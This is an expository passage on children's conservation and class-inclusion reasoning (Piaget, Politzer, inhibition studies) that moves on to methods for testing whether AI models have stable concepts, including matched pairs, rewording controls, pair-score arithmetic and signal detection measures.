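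Two studies measured children's brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging. The first, in 2011, compared preschool and school-age children and linked the move from failing to passing with activity in a network in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, which is involved in number and the control of thought. In the second, Poirel and colleagues measured activity in the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain, which matures late) while schoolchildren solved the number task. Activity during successful answers correlated with the children's scores on a separate test of inhibition, in which they had to hold back an automatic response.

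These correlations fit the inhibition account but do not establish it. Children who pass are usually older, and older children differ in memory, language and schooling as well as in self-control. The frontal and parietal regions also have several functions, including processing number, so activity there does not show which function the child is using. Zhang and colleagues (2008) found different brain waves in conservers and non-conservers, and ShortCutsTV concludes in its notes that the difference between the children is not purely a product of misleading interviews. But brain activity should also differ between a child who misreads the question and one who understands it.

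Studying children who fail is a more direct way to look for hidden competence. In *The smart non-conserver*, De Neys, Lubin and Houdé (2014) gave preschoolers the classic number-conservation task and a control version in which the length of the rows did not suggest a wrong answer, and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Children who failed the classic task were much less confident in that answer than in their control answer. If they had fully believed that a longer row has more, they should have been equally confident in both.

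A child's doubt shows that the child noticed something wrong, but not what it was. The child might sense that the number has not changed, or might see that one row is longer and the other more crowded and be unsure which to go by. Piaget did not credit children who wavered in this way with the concept of conservation.

Houdé and Borst acknowledge that better inhibition is necessary for conceptual development but probably not sufficient. A child who suppresses the length rule still needs some reason to think that the rows are equal. Counting could provide that reason for four counters but not for a ball of clay, and most inhibition experiments have used number. A more informative experiment would train children to resist misleading first impressions without teaching them anything about quantity, then give them both ordinary conservation problems and non-conserving controls. Children for whom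 the length rule was the only obstacle should then begin to answer both kinds correctly, with clay and water as well as with counters.

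## Class inclusion and the ambiguity of its question

Critics of the conservation tasks argued that children misunderstand what the adult is asking. Their argument is stronger for class inclusion, where the misunderstanding may come from one word. If a child takes "flowers" in "Are there more asters or more flowers?" to mean the flowers that are not asters, then "more asters" is the right answer.

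The task is supposed to test a simple relation. Let *F* be the number of flowers in the picture, *a* the number of asters and *t* the number of tulips. Every flower is an aster or a tulip and none is both, so *F* = *a* + *t*, or 8 = 5 + 3. Neither *a* nor *t* can be negative, so the superclass can't be smaller than either subclass, and it outnumbers the asters by the number of tulips. To compare flowers with asters, though, a child has to count each aster twice, once as an aster and once as a flower.

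### Piaget's explanation and two kinds of judgement

Piaget thought that young children could not keep an aster in both classes at once. As Gelman and Baillargeon explain his account, a preoperational child can add asters and tulips together to make flowers. But comparing asters with flowers also requires the inverse step, subtracting the tulips from the flowers, and the child cannot do this while still thinking of the flowers as a whole. Once the child mentally separates the asters, the whole class is no longer in mind and only the tulips are left to compare them with, so a child shown five asters and three tulips answers "more asters". Piaget saw this as the same lack of reversibility that he found in conservation.

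Piaget's explanation fits the error, but so does the simpler one that the child took "flowers" to mean the tulips. In both cases the child compares the two subclasses, either because they cannot compare a subclass with the whole class, as Piaget thought, or because they thought the question was about the two subclasses.

Politzer distinguishes two kinds of judgement that a correct answer might show. In a simple judgement of inclusion, the child looks at the picture and finds that there are more flowers than asters. In a necessary judgement, the child knows that there must be more flowers, whatever the picture contains, as long as some of the flowers are not asters. Suppose an adult covers the picture and says only that it shows some asters and some tulips. Only a child who can make the necessary judgement can then work out that there are more flowers than asters, because there is nothing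 to count.

As with conservation, Piaget was interested in necessity. Most later researchers outside his tradition were interested in the simple judgement but kept using his question. Politzer accepts that the question may be a fair test of necessity if the child also has to give reasons, but he argues that it is not a fair test of the simple judgement. His experiments contradict Piaget less than they might seem to, because a child could pass all of them by looking and counting.

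It is an old puzzle why children of about three can use both a narrow and a broad name for the same object, yet on the usual figures fail the class-inclusion question for another five years.

### Politzer's argument

Speakers can use the name of a class for the whole class or for part of it. Politzer's example is a 1980s advertising slogan, "Don't buy a car, buy a Saab". A Saab is a car, so the slogan would be contradictory if "car" covered every car. Readers take "car" to mean any car other than a Saab. Linguists call it privative ambiguity when a word has a broad sense and a narrower one within it. "Flowers" can likewise mean all eight flowers or just the ones that nobody has mentioned yet.

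The next premise is that naming a part first makes the narrower reading more likely. After "asters", a listener expects another kind of flower. An adult who wanted to compare a part with the whole would normally say "all the flowers".

Politzer then considers how a child chooses between the two readings. Schoolchildren know that an adult who asks this sort of question usually knows the answer and wants to find out whether they do. Children of five to seven are learning to count and add, so they assume the adult wants to see whether they can. They can show these skills with either comparison, but comparing five with three is easier than comparing five with five plus three. It is also more familiar, since people rarely compare a class with a part of itself in daily life. So the child compares the asters with the tulips and correctly reports that there are more asters.

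If these premises are true, answering "more asters" to the standard question does not show whether the child understands inclusion.

Nearly everyone, including Piaget, agrees that children who fail are comparing the two subclasses. Politzer cites an experiment in which Ahr and Youniss showed children four dogs and four cats and asked them to compare the dogs with the animals. About half answered "the same" when asked which there were more of, and the great majority did when asked which there were fewer of. That answer makes sense only if they were comparing the dogs with the cats.

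Trabasso and colleagues found further evidence by naming the smaller subclass in the question, as in "Are there more flowers or more tulips?" More than 90% of answers were correct, compared with between a third and two thirds on the standard question. A child who takes "flowers" to mean the asters, the larger subclass, will answer "flowers" and be right by accident, so the standard question has to name the larger subclass.

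### Testing the ambiguity

In Politzer's first experiment, 30 children aged about six and a half to seven and a half pointed to objects in pictures instead of answering the class-inclusion question. One picture showed five asters and three tulips, and the other showed four bananas and three apples. For one picture, Politzer asked them to point to the whole class and then to the larger subclass. For the other, he reversed the order. When "Show me the flowers" or "Show me the fruit" came first, 27 of the 30 children pointed to everything. When it followed a request for the asters or the bananas, only 16 did, and the other 14 pointed only to the smaller subclass. With this order, a few children paused with a hand above the picture and then included the rest.

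This is direct evidence for the first two premises. The same children, looking at similar pictures, changed what they meant by a class name because of what the adult had just said. Smith and Rizzo had already found that about two thirds of four- and five-year-olds accepted a puppet's use of "flowers" both for the roses alone and for all the flowers, so children know both uses well before school age.

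In the second experiment, Politzer tried to remove the ambiguity. He asked 42 kindergarten children, aged five to six, both the standard question and a modified one that named all three classes, such as "Are there more tulips or more asters or more flowers?" Before the modified question, each child pointed to the two subclasses and then to the whole class. Of the 21 children who got the standard question first, 3 passed it, compared with 10 of the 21 who got the modified question first. Children usually pointed to the subclasses immediately but took several seconds to find "the flowers", and the experimenter often had to say "*all* the flowers" before they answered.

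A third experiment showed that naming all three classes helped even when children did the same pointing before both questions. The fourth, with 386 children, separated the effects of pointing and naming and covered a wider range of ages. The table gives the percentage who answered the first question correctly. Only the six- and seven-year-olds received the versions with a single change.

| Median age | Standard question | Standard question after pointing to all three classes | Question naming all three classes | Both changes |
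|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | – | – | 52.0 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 55.9 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 61.3 | 38.7 | 96.6 |
| 8 | 42.4 | – | – | 97.0 |

Most strikingly, fewer than one in five seven-year-olds passed the standard question, but nearly all passed the clearer one. This is strong evidence that these children could compare a whole with its part. Of the seven-year-olds who first answered one of the clearer versions, 62% then passed the standard question, although nobody had told them whether their first answer was right. They had probably learned what the experimenter meant by the word, since a single question without feedback is unlikely to have taught them a new kind of reasoning.

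Politzer concludes that children can make the simple judgement from about five, three to four years earlier than psychologists had thought. The evidence for five- and six-year-olds is weaker, since they only just pass the usual mark of 50%. Children hardly ever choose the smallest class (2 of 71 did in his fifth experiment), so a child who didn't know the answer could score about 50% by picking one of the other two names at random. The score of 6% on the standard question shows that something was leading the children to the wrong answer, but the 52% on the clearer question may show only that they were no longer being misled.

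About half of the five-year-olds who passed the clearer question also passed the standard one straight afterwards, while none of those who failed the clearer question did. This is one sign that the children were doing more than guessing, but a child who picked the broader name by luck may just have picked it again.

### Other ways of rewording the question

Researchers had been rewording the question for decades before Politzer's experiments. The smallest change was to add the word "all". Shipley (1979), in *The class-inclusion task*, used questions of the form "Which is more, only the lions or all the animals?", and Politzer reports that six- to nine-year-olds' performance rose by a third. Hodkin got a similar result by asking whether there were "more Smarties or more of all the candy". On the ambiguity account, adding "all" works because it rules out the narrower reading.

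McGarrigle, Grieve and Hughes (1978) added a word to a different part of the question. They laid three black toy cows and one white one on their sides and told children of about six that the cows were sleeping. According to Seng, in *Role of task-related factors in assessing young children's logical ability*, 25% of answers were correct when children were asked whether there were more black cows or more cows, and 43% were correct when they were asked whether there were more black cows or more *sleeping* cows. The added word described all four cows and gave the child a reason to include the black ones. Politzer points out that the experiment lacks a useful control, a question with "sleeping" on both sides ("more sleeping black cows or more sleeping cows"). If the ambiguity account is right, that question should help much less.

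Wilkinson gave each class a visible feature. In one picture, three adults each had a chair and two of them, both women, also had a picnic basket. Children were right 23% of the time on a standard question about mothers and grown-ups, and 60% of the time when asked whether more grown-ups had a picnic basket or a chair. But as Seng notes, a child can answer the easier question by counting baskets and chairs, which are separate sets of objects. The child then doesn't have to think of the women as part of a larger class.

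Markman made the most effective change by replacing the class name with the name of a collection. Her materials included four baby dogs and two grown ones. She asked seven-year-olds whether the owner of the baby dogs or the owner of the dogs would have more pets, and none of them passed. When she replaced "the dogs" with "the family", more than half passed.

Markman and Seibert explained such results by how collections are organised. The members of a family are related to one another in definite ways, so a child may find it easier to keep the family in mind while thinking about the babies. Politzer thinks the effect comes from the word, since nobody would call the two grown dogs "the family". To test the two explanations, he compared tightly organised collections with loose ones. Ten members of a psychology department rated a list of collections, and he kept the four strongest, such as a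 jazz orchestra and a family of cats, and the four weakest, such as a bag of marbles and a pile of plates. Thirty-six five-year-olds then answered a question about each. If organisation were what helps, the strong collections should have been easier, but the children made errors on 28.5% of the questions about them and 27.1% of those about the weak ones.

However, collection questions change what the child has to understand, because a kitten is not a family in the way that an aster is a flower. A child may understand that a family includes more cats than just the kittens without understanding that one thing can belong to two classes at different levels.

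Gelman and Baillargeon describe an experiment in which this difference confused even teenagers. Markman and colleagues taught children aged 6 to 17 made-up names for a class and its two subclasses. Among those who only saw the groups and heard the names, children as old as 14 treated the broader name as the name of a collection. They denied that it applied to any single member, and when the experimenter asked for one, they picked up several. Children who also heard that the subclasses were "kinds of" the larger class understood the name correctly. Success with "family" is therefore good evidence that a child can compare a whole with a part, but weaker evidence that the child understands classes.

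### Comparing classes that are not nested

If Piaget was right that children lose the whole when they isolate a part, they should succeed when neither class contains the other. McGarrigle and colleagues tested this with two black cows, two white cows, three black horses and one white horse, asking whether there were more black horses or more cows. The correct answer is cows, by four to three, and thinking about the horses does not break up the class of cows. Most five-year-olds still failed, and their explanations suggested that they were comparing the black horses with the *black* cows.

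Grieve and Garton found the same pattern in four-year-olds. The children were nearly perfect when the question described both classes in equal detail, as in "more black horses or more black cows". They almost always failed when it gave a colour for only one, whether or not one class included the other. Gold then asked children aged five to nine to justify their answers. Of those who failed, about a third had added "black" to the cows, another third had dropped "black" from the horses, and a tenth had changed the cows to white cows. Nearly all of these changes make the two descriptions equally detailed.

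Shipley and Kuhn (1983) turned this observation into a principle they called "equally detailed alternatives". When a question specifies a feature such as colour for one class, children expect the other class to have a value for that feature too, and supply one if it is missing. In the standard task, "asters" specifies a kind of flower, so the child looks for another kind and finds the tulips. The principle and the ambiguity account therefore predict the same wrong answer to the standard question.

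Shipley and Kuhn's principle better explains children's answers about the cows and horses. If "cows" could mean only "all the cows" or "the ones not yet mentioned", it is not clear why a child would take it to mean the black ones. Politzer replies that a speaker who mentions a colour suggests that colour matters to the comparison, so the listener applies it to both classes. This is plausible, but it adds their principle to his account more than it refutes the principle.

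His account better explains results with untypical animals. Carson and Abrahamson found that children were more successful with five dogs and three bees ("more dogs or more animals?") than with five flies and three horses ("more flies or more animals?"). Both questions have the same level of detail, but people seldom say "animals" when they mean bees, so a child is less likely to take the word as referring to the smaller subclass. The principle also doesn't explain why "family" helps.

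Shipley's own earlier explanation was grammatical. According to *The class-inclusion task*, children confuse comparisons between whole classes with comparisons between their members. It is odd to say that a lion is bigger than an animal, because a lion is an animal. A speaker would say "than other animals". Children may wrongly apply this restriction to questions about how many there are.

A more mechanical explanation comes from Abrahamsen (1981), in *Why Some Modified Class Inclusion Tasks Are Easy for Young Children*. In her model, a young child divides the picture into separate groups, then takes each name in the question and looks for a group that fits it, stopping at the first one. Suppose there are five horses and three dogs:

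- The standard question mentions "horses", and the child assigns the name to the horses.
- It then mentions "animals". The child looks at the next group, finds that dogs are animals and stops, so the comparison is five against three.
- If the question also names the dogs, each group already has a name when the child comes to "animals". The child may not give two names exactly the same members, so the search has to go on until "animals" covers both groups, and the comparison is five against eight.

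Older children search every group for every name, so they do not need this help. The model accounts for the benefit of naming all three classes without assuming that children guess what the adult wants.

Under this model, a young child can also pass for the wrong reason. Shown four horses, two dogs, two cats and two pigs, the child applies "animals" to everything except the horses. The child then compares four horses with six other animals and correctly answers "more animals" without counting the horses as animals. Young children do find this version easy, but their success is not evidence that they understand inclusion. The same is true of any picture in which the named subclass makes up less than half of the whole.

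### Errors in older children and adults

If the wording of the question causes errors, people who certainly understand inclusion should sometimes make them too. Agnoli asked children aged 9, 11 and 13 whether there are more ladies or more tanned ladies on the beach in summer, and they were wrong 62% of the time. When she asked about *pale* ladies instead, they were wrong 28% of the time. A 13-year-old knows that every tanned lady is a lady, so many of the children had presumably taken "ladies" to mean ladies without a tan, who are few on a beach in summer.

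Winer and Falkner led adults into errors with one misleading question. They showed adults a dog and asked one group, "Is it a dog or an animal?" and a second group, "Is it a dog or an animal, or both?" Each group then answered a class-inclusion question about animals. The researchers repeated this procedure with other concepts, for a total of four. More than half of the adults in the first group made at least one error, compared with fewer than 10% in the second. The opening question had implied to the first group that "dog" and "animal" were alternatives, and they kept using the words that way.

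Adults who answer correctly may still have to resist comparing the subclasses. Houdé and Borst describe a negative-priming experiment in which Borst, Pineau and colleagues (2013) tested ten-year-olds and adults with coloured shapes, such as eight green squares and four blue ones. Participants first judged whether there were more green squares than squares, then whether there were more green squares than blue squares, which does require comparing the subclasses. Both age groups answered the second question more slowly than when it followed a question about whether the squares were all the same colour, though the slowing was smaller in adults.

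The researchers attribute the slowing to inhibition. Some of the slowing might come from switching between two kinds of comparison, because the control question did not ask about numbers. Either way, the result is compatible with the ambiguity account, because someone who rejects the narrower reading of "squares" also has to set aside a comparison of the two colours.

### Objections to the ambiguity account

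The most serious objection to this explanation is that the question is equally ambiguous for a child of five and a child of nine, so the ambiguity alone can't explain why the older child passes. Carpendale, McBride and Chapman (1996) rejected this kind of explanation for that reason, even though their own experiment seemed to support it. Children in the experiment did much better on "more horses or more animals?" right after answering "more horses or more cows?", which suggests that the change of wording made the meaning clearer.

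Politzer answers that children's guesses about the adult's purpose change with age. By about eight, they no longer take pride in being able to count. They are beginning to understand riddles that depend on double meanings and to think about why some things must be true. They can notice that "flowers" has two possible meanings and work out that an adult who meant the tulips would have said "tulips". They can also show off something they have recently learned, that a whole is larger than its part.

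This explanation is reasonable, but most of the evidence for it is that these abilities appear at around the same age. Politzer did not ask children what they thought the experimenter wanted to know, or check whether the ones who understood riddles were the ones who passed. In his own results, success on the clearest version of the question rose from 56% at six to 97% at seven. The wording was the same for both ages, so the older children must have been better at something besides guessing what an ambiguous question meant, perhaps counting the whole class and remembering the total, or keeping three names in mind.

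The psychologists Brainerd and Reyna attribute the difficulty to memory and attention. In their fuzzy-trace theory, a mature reasoner answers without counting, by applying the rule that a class which includes another must have more members. Young children may know the rule but fail to use it because the visible difference between the subclasses attracts their attention. Wohlwill's early finding that children did better when they heard the problem without seeing pictures seemed to fit this account, since the pictures could have been the distraction. But the spoken problems also mentioned the smaller subclass. One asked whether a person with four apples and three pears has more apples or more things to eat. When Brainerd and Kaszor turned the picture face down without naming the smaller subclass, the improvement disappeared, so the extra name is the likelier cause of Wohlwill's result.

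Children might also have answered the clearer question correctly by choosing the last thing they heard, because the name of the superclass always came last in Politzer's main experiments. He points out that it also came last in the standard question, which most of them failed. His fifth experiment tested this more directly. He showed 71 children of about six a picture of five pears and three bananas and asked a question naming pears, bananas and fruit, with a different group for each of the six possible orders. When "fruit" came last, 13 of 24 children chose it, and 13 of 24 also chose it when it came in the middle, so they were not just repeating the final word. When it came first, only 5 of 23 chose it.

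That last figure is also hard to reconcile with Politzer's account. All 71 children had pointed to the classes beforehand, and every question named all three, so the meaning should have been clear whatever order the names came in. He suggests that children lose track of "fruit" if they hear it before both of the other names. If so, memory is part of the difficulty, much as it was for some of the children who failed the conservation tasks.

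Teaching can give the answer away too. Kohnstamm told children aged five to seven that the asters are flowers as well, so there are always more flowers. Most of them then succeeded, but they could have done so just by learning to name the broader class. Judd and Mervis instead had five-year-olds count the whole class and its parts and notice when the totals contradicted their answer. Gelman and Baillargeon report that after training on only three problems, 23 of 30 children made no errors on the later tests. This is better evidence of understanding, though the children could still have learned to name the broader class, because it was always the right answer.

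The same weakness affects Politzer's experiments, where every correct answer was the name of the superclass. One remedy is to ask which class has *fewer* members, so that the correct answer to the standard picture becomes "asters", but children may not understand the word "fewer". Seng found that three- to six-year-olds in a Singapore project did not understand words such as "more", "less" and "same", so a wrong answer from a child of that age might again reflect the wording. Comparisons between classes that are not nested avoid this problem. With four cows and three black horses, the answer is "cows", and adding two more black horses changes it to "black horses" without changing the question.

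## How to tell a stable concept from a surface pattern

To detect habits such as always naming the broader class or always saying "the same", a researcher has to vary the problems and see which variations change the answer.

In a test, a system counts as having a stable concept if its answer changes whenever the relevant quantity or class changes and stays the same when only the appearance or wording changes. Let *r* be the true relation between two rows of coins (the upper row has more, the lower row has more, or they are equal), and let *s* be everything else about the problem, such as the colour of the coins, their spacing and the phrasing of the question. A system with a stable concept of number answers *r* whatever *s* is. Someone who always says "the same" ignores both *r* and *s*. Someone who judges by length changes their answer when the spacing changes, even if *r* does not.

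A concept that holds for every *s* is an ideal, since no test can cover every possible look and wording. We would still credit a six-year-old with the concept if she failed with rows of ten thousand coins. A claim that a model has a stable concept should therefore state the range it covers, such as rows of up to twenty coins in clear photographs.

### From passing to having the concept

Suppose a vision-language model gets 90% of a set of conservation problems right. A researcher can conclude that it has the concept only if every claim in the left-hand column below is true, and any of them could be false despite that score.

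| Claim | How it could be false | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The score is not luck | The test was short, or the answers vary from one attempt to the next | Many problems, repeated trials |
| The answers depend on the scene | The model gives a default answer | Removing the image, matched pairs |
| They depend on the quantity in the scene | They depend on length, height or a visible hand | Matched pairs, irrelevant variation |
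| They do not depend on how the question is put | The model recognises a phrase or prefers one answer word | Rewording, changing the order of the options |
| They would stay right on other kinds of problem | The model uses a rule that works only for this set | Problems built differently from the original set |
| Nothing without the concept could do all this | Models misunderstand in ways nobody has thought of | No single control |

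*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) treats an understanding of a concept, right or wrong, as a function that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. Only one function is correct, and people hold a limited number of incorrect ones. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will misjudge haikus in a consistent way. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct function can answer entirely correctly. Exams can test people's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways.

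An exam designed for people is also valid for models if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people, or at least if no misunderstanding peculiar to models allows them to answer every question correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concept correctly 94.2% of the time, but when they had to judge whether an example fitted a concept they had just defined, they were wrong a little more than a quarter of the time. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may do much better, but the condition for a valid exam does not depend on the error rate.

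Piaget's number task is a key test for children because it catches those who judge number by the length of a row. It was never meant to catch someone who thinks all rows are equal, since children who are watching closely rarely answer that way.

### Matched pairs with opposite answers

A matched pair is two problems that are as alike as possible but have different correct answers. Luo and colleagues' conserving films and non-conserving controls are one example. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a wider range of concepts and called it "concept hacking". They altered the pictures in 45 problems so that the same question had the opposite answer. A model that gets both versions right is credited with the concept. One that gets only the original right has probably relied on a shortcut. Li and colleagues count a model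 that gets the original wrong as lacking the concept, even if it gets the altered version right, because faulty reasoning can produce the correct answer to the altered version by accident.

This classification makes sense for a pattern across many pairs but not for a single pair. If every question had three options, a random guesser would get both versions right in about five of the 45 pairs and appear to use a shortcut in about ten.

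One control per problem may also fail to detect a simple rule such as judging by length, which gives the right answer if the experimenter always adds a coin while spreading the row. A fuller set starts from two equal rows. The experimenter spreads or squeezes one of them and also adds a coin, removes a coin or does neither, which makes six problems. If the change in spacing is large enough, always picking the longer row, always picking the more crowded row and always saying "the same" each give two correct answers out of six.

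A model could still get all six right by looking for a hand that adds or removes something or, in a written problem, for the words "adds" and "removes". To rule this out, the experimenter can add a coin to each row, or add a coin to one row and then take it away. The hand or the words still appear, but the correct answer is now "the same".

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of balance to test whether models can tell when a tool is worth using. A typical set of four questions pairs a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier with each of two rooms, one very dry and the other dangerously wet. Each tool helps in one room and does harm in the other, so neither the tool nor the room alone determines the answer. The design also distinguishes between two kinds of model that answer yes to both humidifier questions. A model that ignores the room favours yes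 equally strongly in both cases, while one that takes the room into account but is biased towards yes favours it more strongly for the dry room.

### Removing the image

If a model gives the same answer with and without the picture, the picture may not have affected its response. Luo and colleagues repeated their questions to 62 models with blank white images, and then with no images. The correct answer can't be known in either case, so the models' strong preference for "the same" reveals a default answer.

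A default answer can be reasonable. A person forced to answer without seeing the coins might also choose "the same", since most things people do to a row of coins don't change the number. The researchers therefore tried adding an "I don't know" option. The default becomes a problem when the model keeps giving it after the picture is restored and contradicts it, so the blank-image result is informative only alongside the non-conserving controls.

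### Irrelevant variation and rewording

A model might recognise a particular picture or layout from its training. To make this less likely, Luo and colleagues filmed 48 configurations for each of the four quantities, varying features such as the number, size and colour of the objects, the shape of the container and the direction of the movement. The order of the answer options is also irrelevant, so Li and colleagues rotated the options through every position and scored the share of versions answered correctly. They did not require a model to get every version right, because a guesser would do so only once in 27 attempts on a question with three options, and far less often with more options.

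Small changes in how a question is presented can affect whether a model answers it correctly. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports how models answered 2,365 multiple-choice questions under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. The accuracy of one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, varied by 26 percentage points. The number of examples accounted for 73% of the variation and wording for 19%, while option order had almost no effect. Even for models with seven billion parameters, the pattern of right and wrong answers under a single combination was at best a moderately reliable guide to which questions were hard for the model. If a researcher uses only one prompt, the particular problems a model fails may reflect the prompt rather than the concepts the model lacks.

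Reversing a question shows whether a model tends to give the same answer word regardless of what it means. Dong and colleagues asked whether using a tool was "a wise choice" and also whether it was "a mistake", so "no" opposed using the tool in the first case and supported it in the second. Of the 16 models tested this way, four had seemed reluctant to use tools mostly because they tended to answer "no". For conservation, a researcher could ask both "Do the rows have the same number?" and "Does one row have more?"

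A model that changes its answer when a question is reworded may be responding correctly to a change in meaning. Politzer's experiments showed that "the flowers" and "all the flowers" can mean different things to a child. Before counting a changed answer as a failure, researchers should check that competent adults treat the two wordings as equivalent.

### Repeated trials

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can answer a problem correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 easy questions arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

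Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Occasional slips are compatible with having the concept, as they are in adults. Failing every time somebody squeezes a row is a different problem. Repeating the questions helps to distinguish occasional slips from consistent failure, but it can't show that a correct answer is general, because a memorised answer will also be right ten times in a row.

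### The arithmetic of the pair score

The pair score is the share of matched pairs in which the model answers both problems correctly. Suppose each question has three options (the upper row has more, the lower row has more, or both have the same), and the correct answer is the upper row for half of the controls and the lower row for the other half.

| Responder | Conserving problems | Controls | Average | Pair score |
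|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "the same" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Says "the same" half the time, otherwise guesses a row | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average makes the first responder look better than a guesser, although neither knows anything about the coins. The guesser has a 1/3 chance of getting each question right, so its expected pair score is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or 11.1%. Luo and colleagues use 33.3% as the chance level for pairs, but that is the chance level for a single question. A model with a pair score of 20% would fall below their chance level even though it did much better than guessing.

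Suppose a responder ignores the scene, says "the same" with probability *p*, and otherwise names either row equally often. The expected pair score is *p* × (1 − *p*)/2, which reaches its maximum of 12.5% when *p* is one half. A pair score reliably above 12.5% therefore shows that something in the scene affects the answers, though it may not be the number of coins. Short tests are unreliable, since a random guesser has about a 65% chance of getting at least one pair out of nine right.

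A reader also cannot calculate the pair score from the two separate scores. A model that scores 80% on conserving problems and 60% on controls could have a pair score anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how many of its errors fall in the same pairs.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

The pair score penalises a default answer, but a low score can mean either that the model failed to notice the change or that it noticed and still tended to answer "the same". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities by measuring sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before giving a particular answer. A criterion away from the neutral point is a bias.

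To apply this to conservation, group the answers into "the same" and "changed". The hit rate *H* is the share of non-conserving controls on which the model says "changed". The false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of conserving problems on which it says so. Dong and colleagues give the usual formulas:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)
- Criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about −1.28 for 10%. A positive *c* means the model is biased against answering "changed". Here are four invented models, each tested on 100 conserving problems and 100 controls.

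| Model | Hits | False alarms | Score on conserving problems | Overall accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 1.28 |
| D | 74% | 26% | 74% | 74% | 1.29 | 0 |

A and C both score 90% on the classic test, which has only conserving problems. But A can tell a changed quantity from an unchanged one to some extent, while C can't. A and B have the same overall accuracy but opposite biases. D is about as sensitive as A and B, but more accurate because it has no bias.

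Dong and colleagues found that two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly equal accuracy (65% and 64%) on a test of when to use a tool, although the first rarely used it and the second used it most of the time. They also retrained four models, which changed how readily the models used the tool (their criterion) without significantly changing how well they could tell when it was needed (their sensitivity). Accuracy rose for models that had used the tool too rarely and fell for those that had used it too often. So if a new version of a model does better on non-conserving controls, it may just be saying "the same" less often, without understanding quantity any better.

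A bias toward one answer can hide a model's ability to tell problems where the number changes from problems where it doesn't, but it cannot push sensitivity below chance. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that sensitivity below chance means the answers rest on something that tends to indicate the wrong answer. Judging by length could have this effect. Suppose the experimenter spreads out one row in the conserving problems, and in the controls adds a coin while squeezing the row back to its old length. Someone who compares lengths will say "changed" on the first kind and "the same" on the second, and be wrong every time.

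The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of problem. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found this false for all three models in a study of 168,000 factual judgements. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also altered sensitivity and criterion together, so comparisons between models are safest when the settings are the same. A high *d′* shows only that the answers reflect some difference between the two sets of problems, so the two sets still have to be well matched.

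### A network that learned to conserve

*A computational analysis of conservation* (Shultz, 1998) gives evidence that a system trained on examples can learn more than surface patterns. It describes a small neural network, which is a set of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. The network had no built-in rule about conservation.

Each training problem gave the length and density of two rows of objects before and after a transformation, and specified which row had changed and how. The changes included adding an object, removing one, stretching a row and squeezing it, as Shultz had explained in an earlier report, *A Generative Neural Network Analysis of Conservation*. The network had to say which row had more, or whether they were equal. It then received the correct answer and adjusted its connections to reduce the error, adding new units as needed.

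The book chapter *Developmental Transitions* reports training each network on 420 of 600 possible problems and testing it on 100 others. The rows began equal in some problems and unequal in others, because otherwise learning to answer "equal" would have been trivial. After training, the networks got nearly all the training problems right and an average of 95% of the new ones, so they had not just memorised the answers.

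Shultz's models also made childlike mistakes as they learned. Their answers at first depended on length, then began to reflect density, and only later combined the two. Shultz traced the early bias to the training problems, in which adding an object usually made a row longer. When he revised the problems so that adding an object changed density but not length, the bias did not appear. This supports the idea, which Houdé and Borst also put forward, that children learn the length rule from what they see. Thomas and colleagues (2009) later used a model based on Shultz's to study variation in performance.

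Saying that a system "only learned from statistics" describes how it was trained and leaves open what it learned. The network first learned a surface pattern and then, with more of the same training, something much closer to a stable concept of number. But its task was very narrow. It received lengths and densities as ready-made numbers, never had to find a coin in a photograph, and had no information about clay or water. Its success proves that learning from examples can produce such a capacity, but does not prove that language models have acquired it.

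The chapter also compares the network with C4.5, a program that learns a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about each problem. Given the same raw numbers, C4.5 got 35% of new problems right. After the researcher recoded the numbers to show which row was longer and which was denser, it got 100%, a higher score than the network's. But its answers did not depend on what had happened to the row or which row had changed.

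One branch of the tree concludes that the left row has more coins if it was longer before the change and is shorter after it. This rule is false in general. For example, if the left row has four coins 10 cm apart and the right row has six coins 3 cm apart, squeezing the left row until its coins are 2 cm apart turns it from the longer row into the shorter one, but it has had fewer coins all along. The 600 problems presumably contained no case like this, or the tree would not have had a perfect score. Testing a system on new problems from the same set can rule out memorisation, but somebody has to think of problems the set left out to test whether the rule works elsewhere.

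### Concepts that hold only in part

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a network has a concept is often too crude. For most of their training, Shultz's networks did better when the smaller row had fewer than 9 objects than when it had more than 15, though the difference disappeared by the end. A partly trained network of this kind has partly acquired conservation. Children are in a similar position when they conserve the amount of clay two or three years before they conserve its weight.

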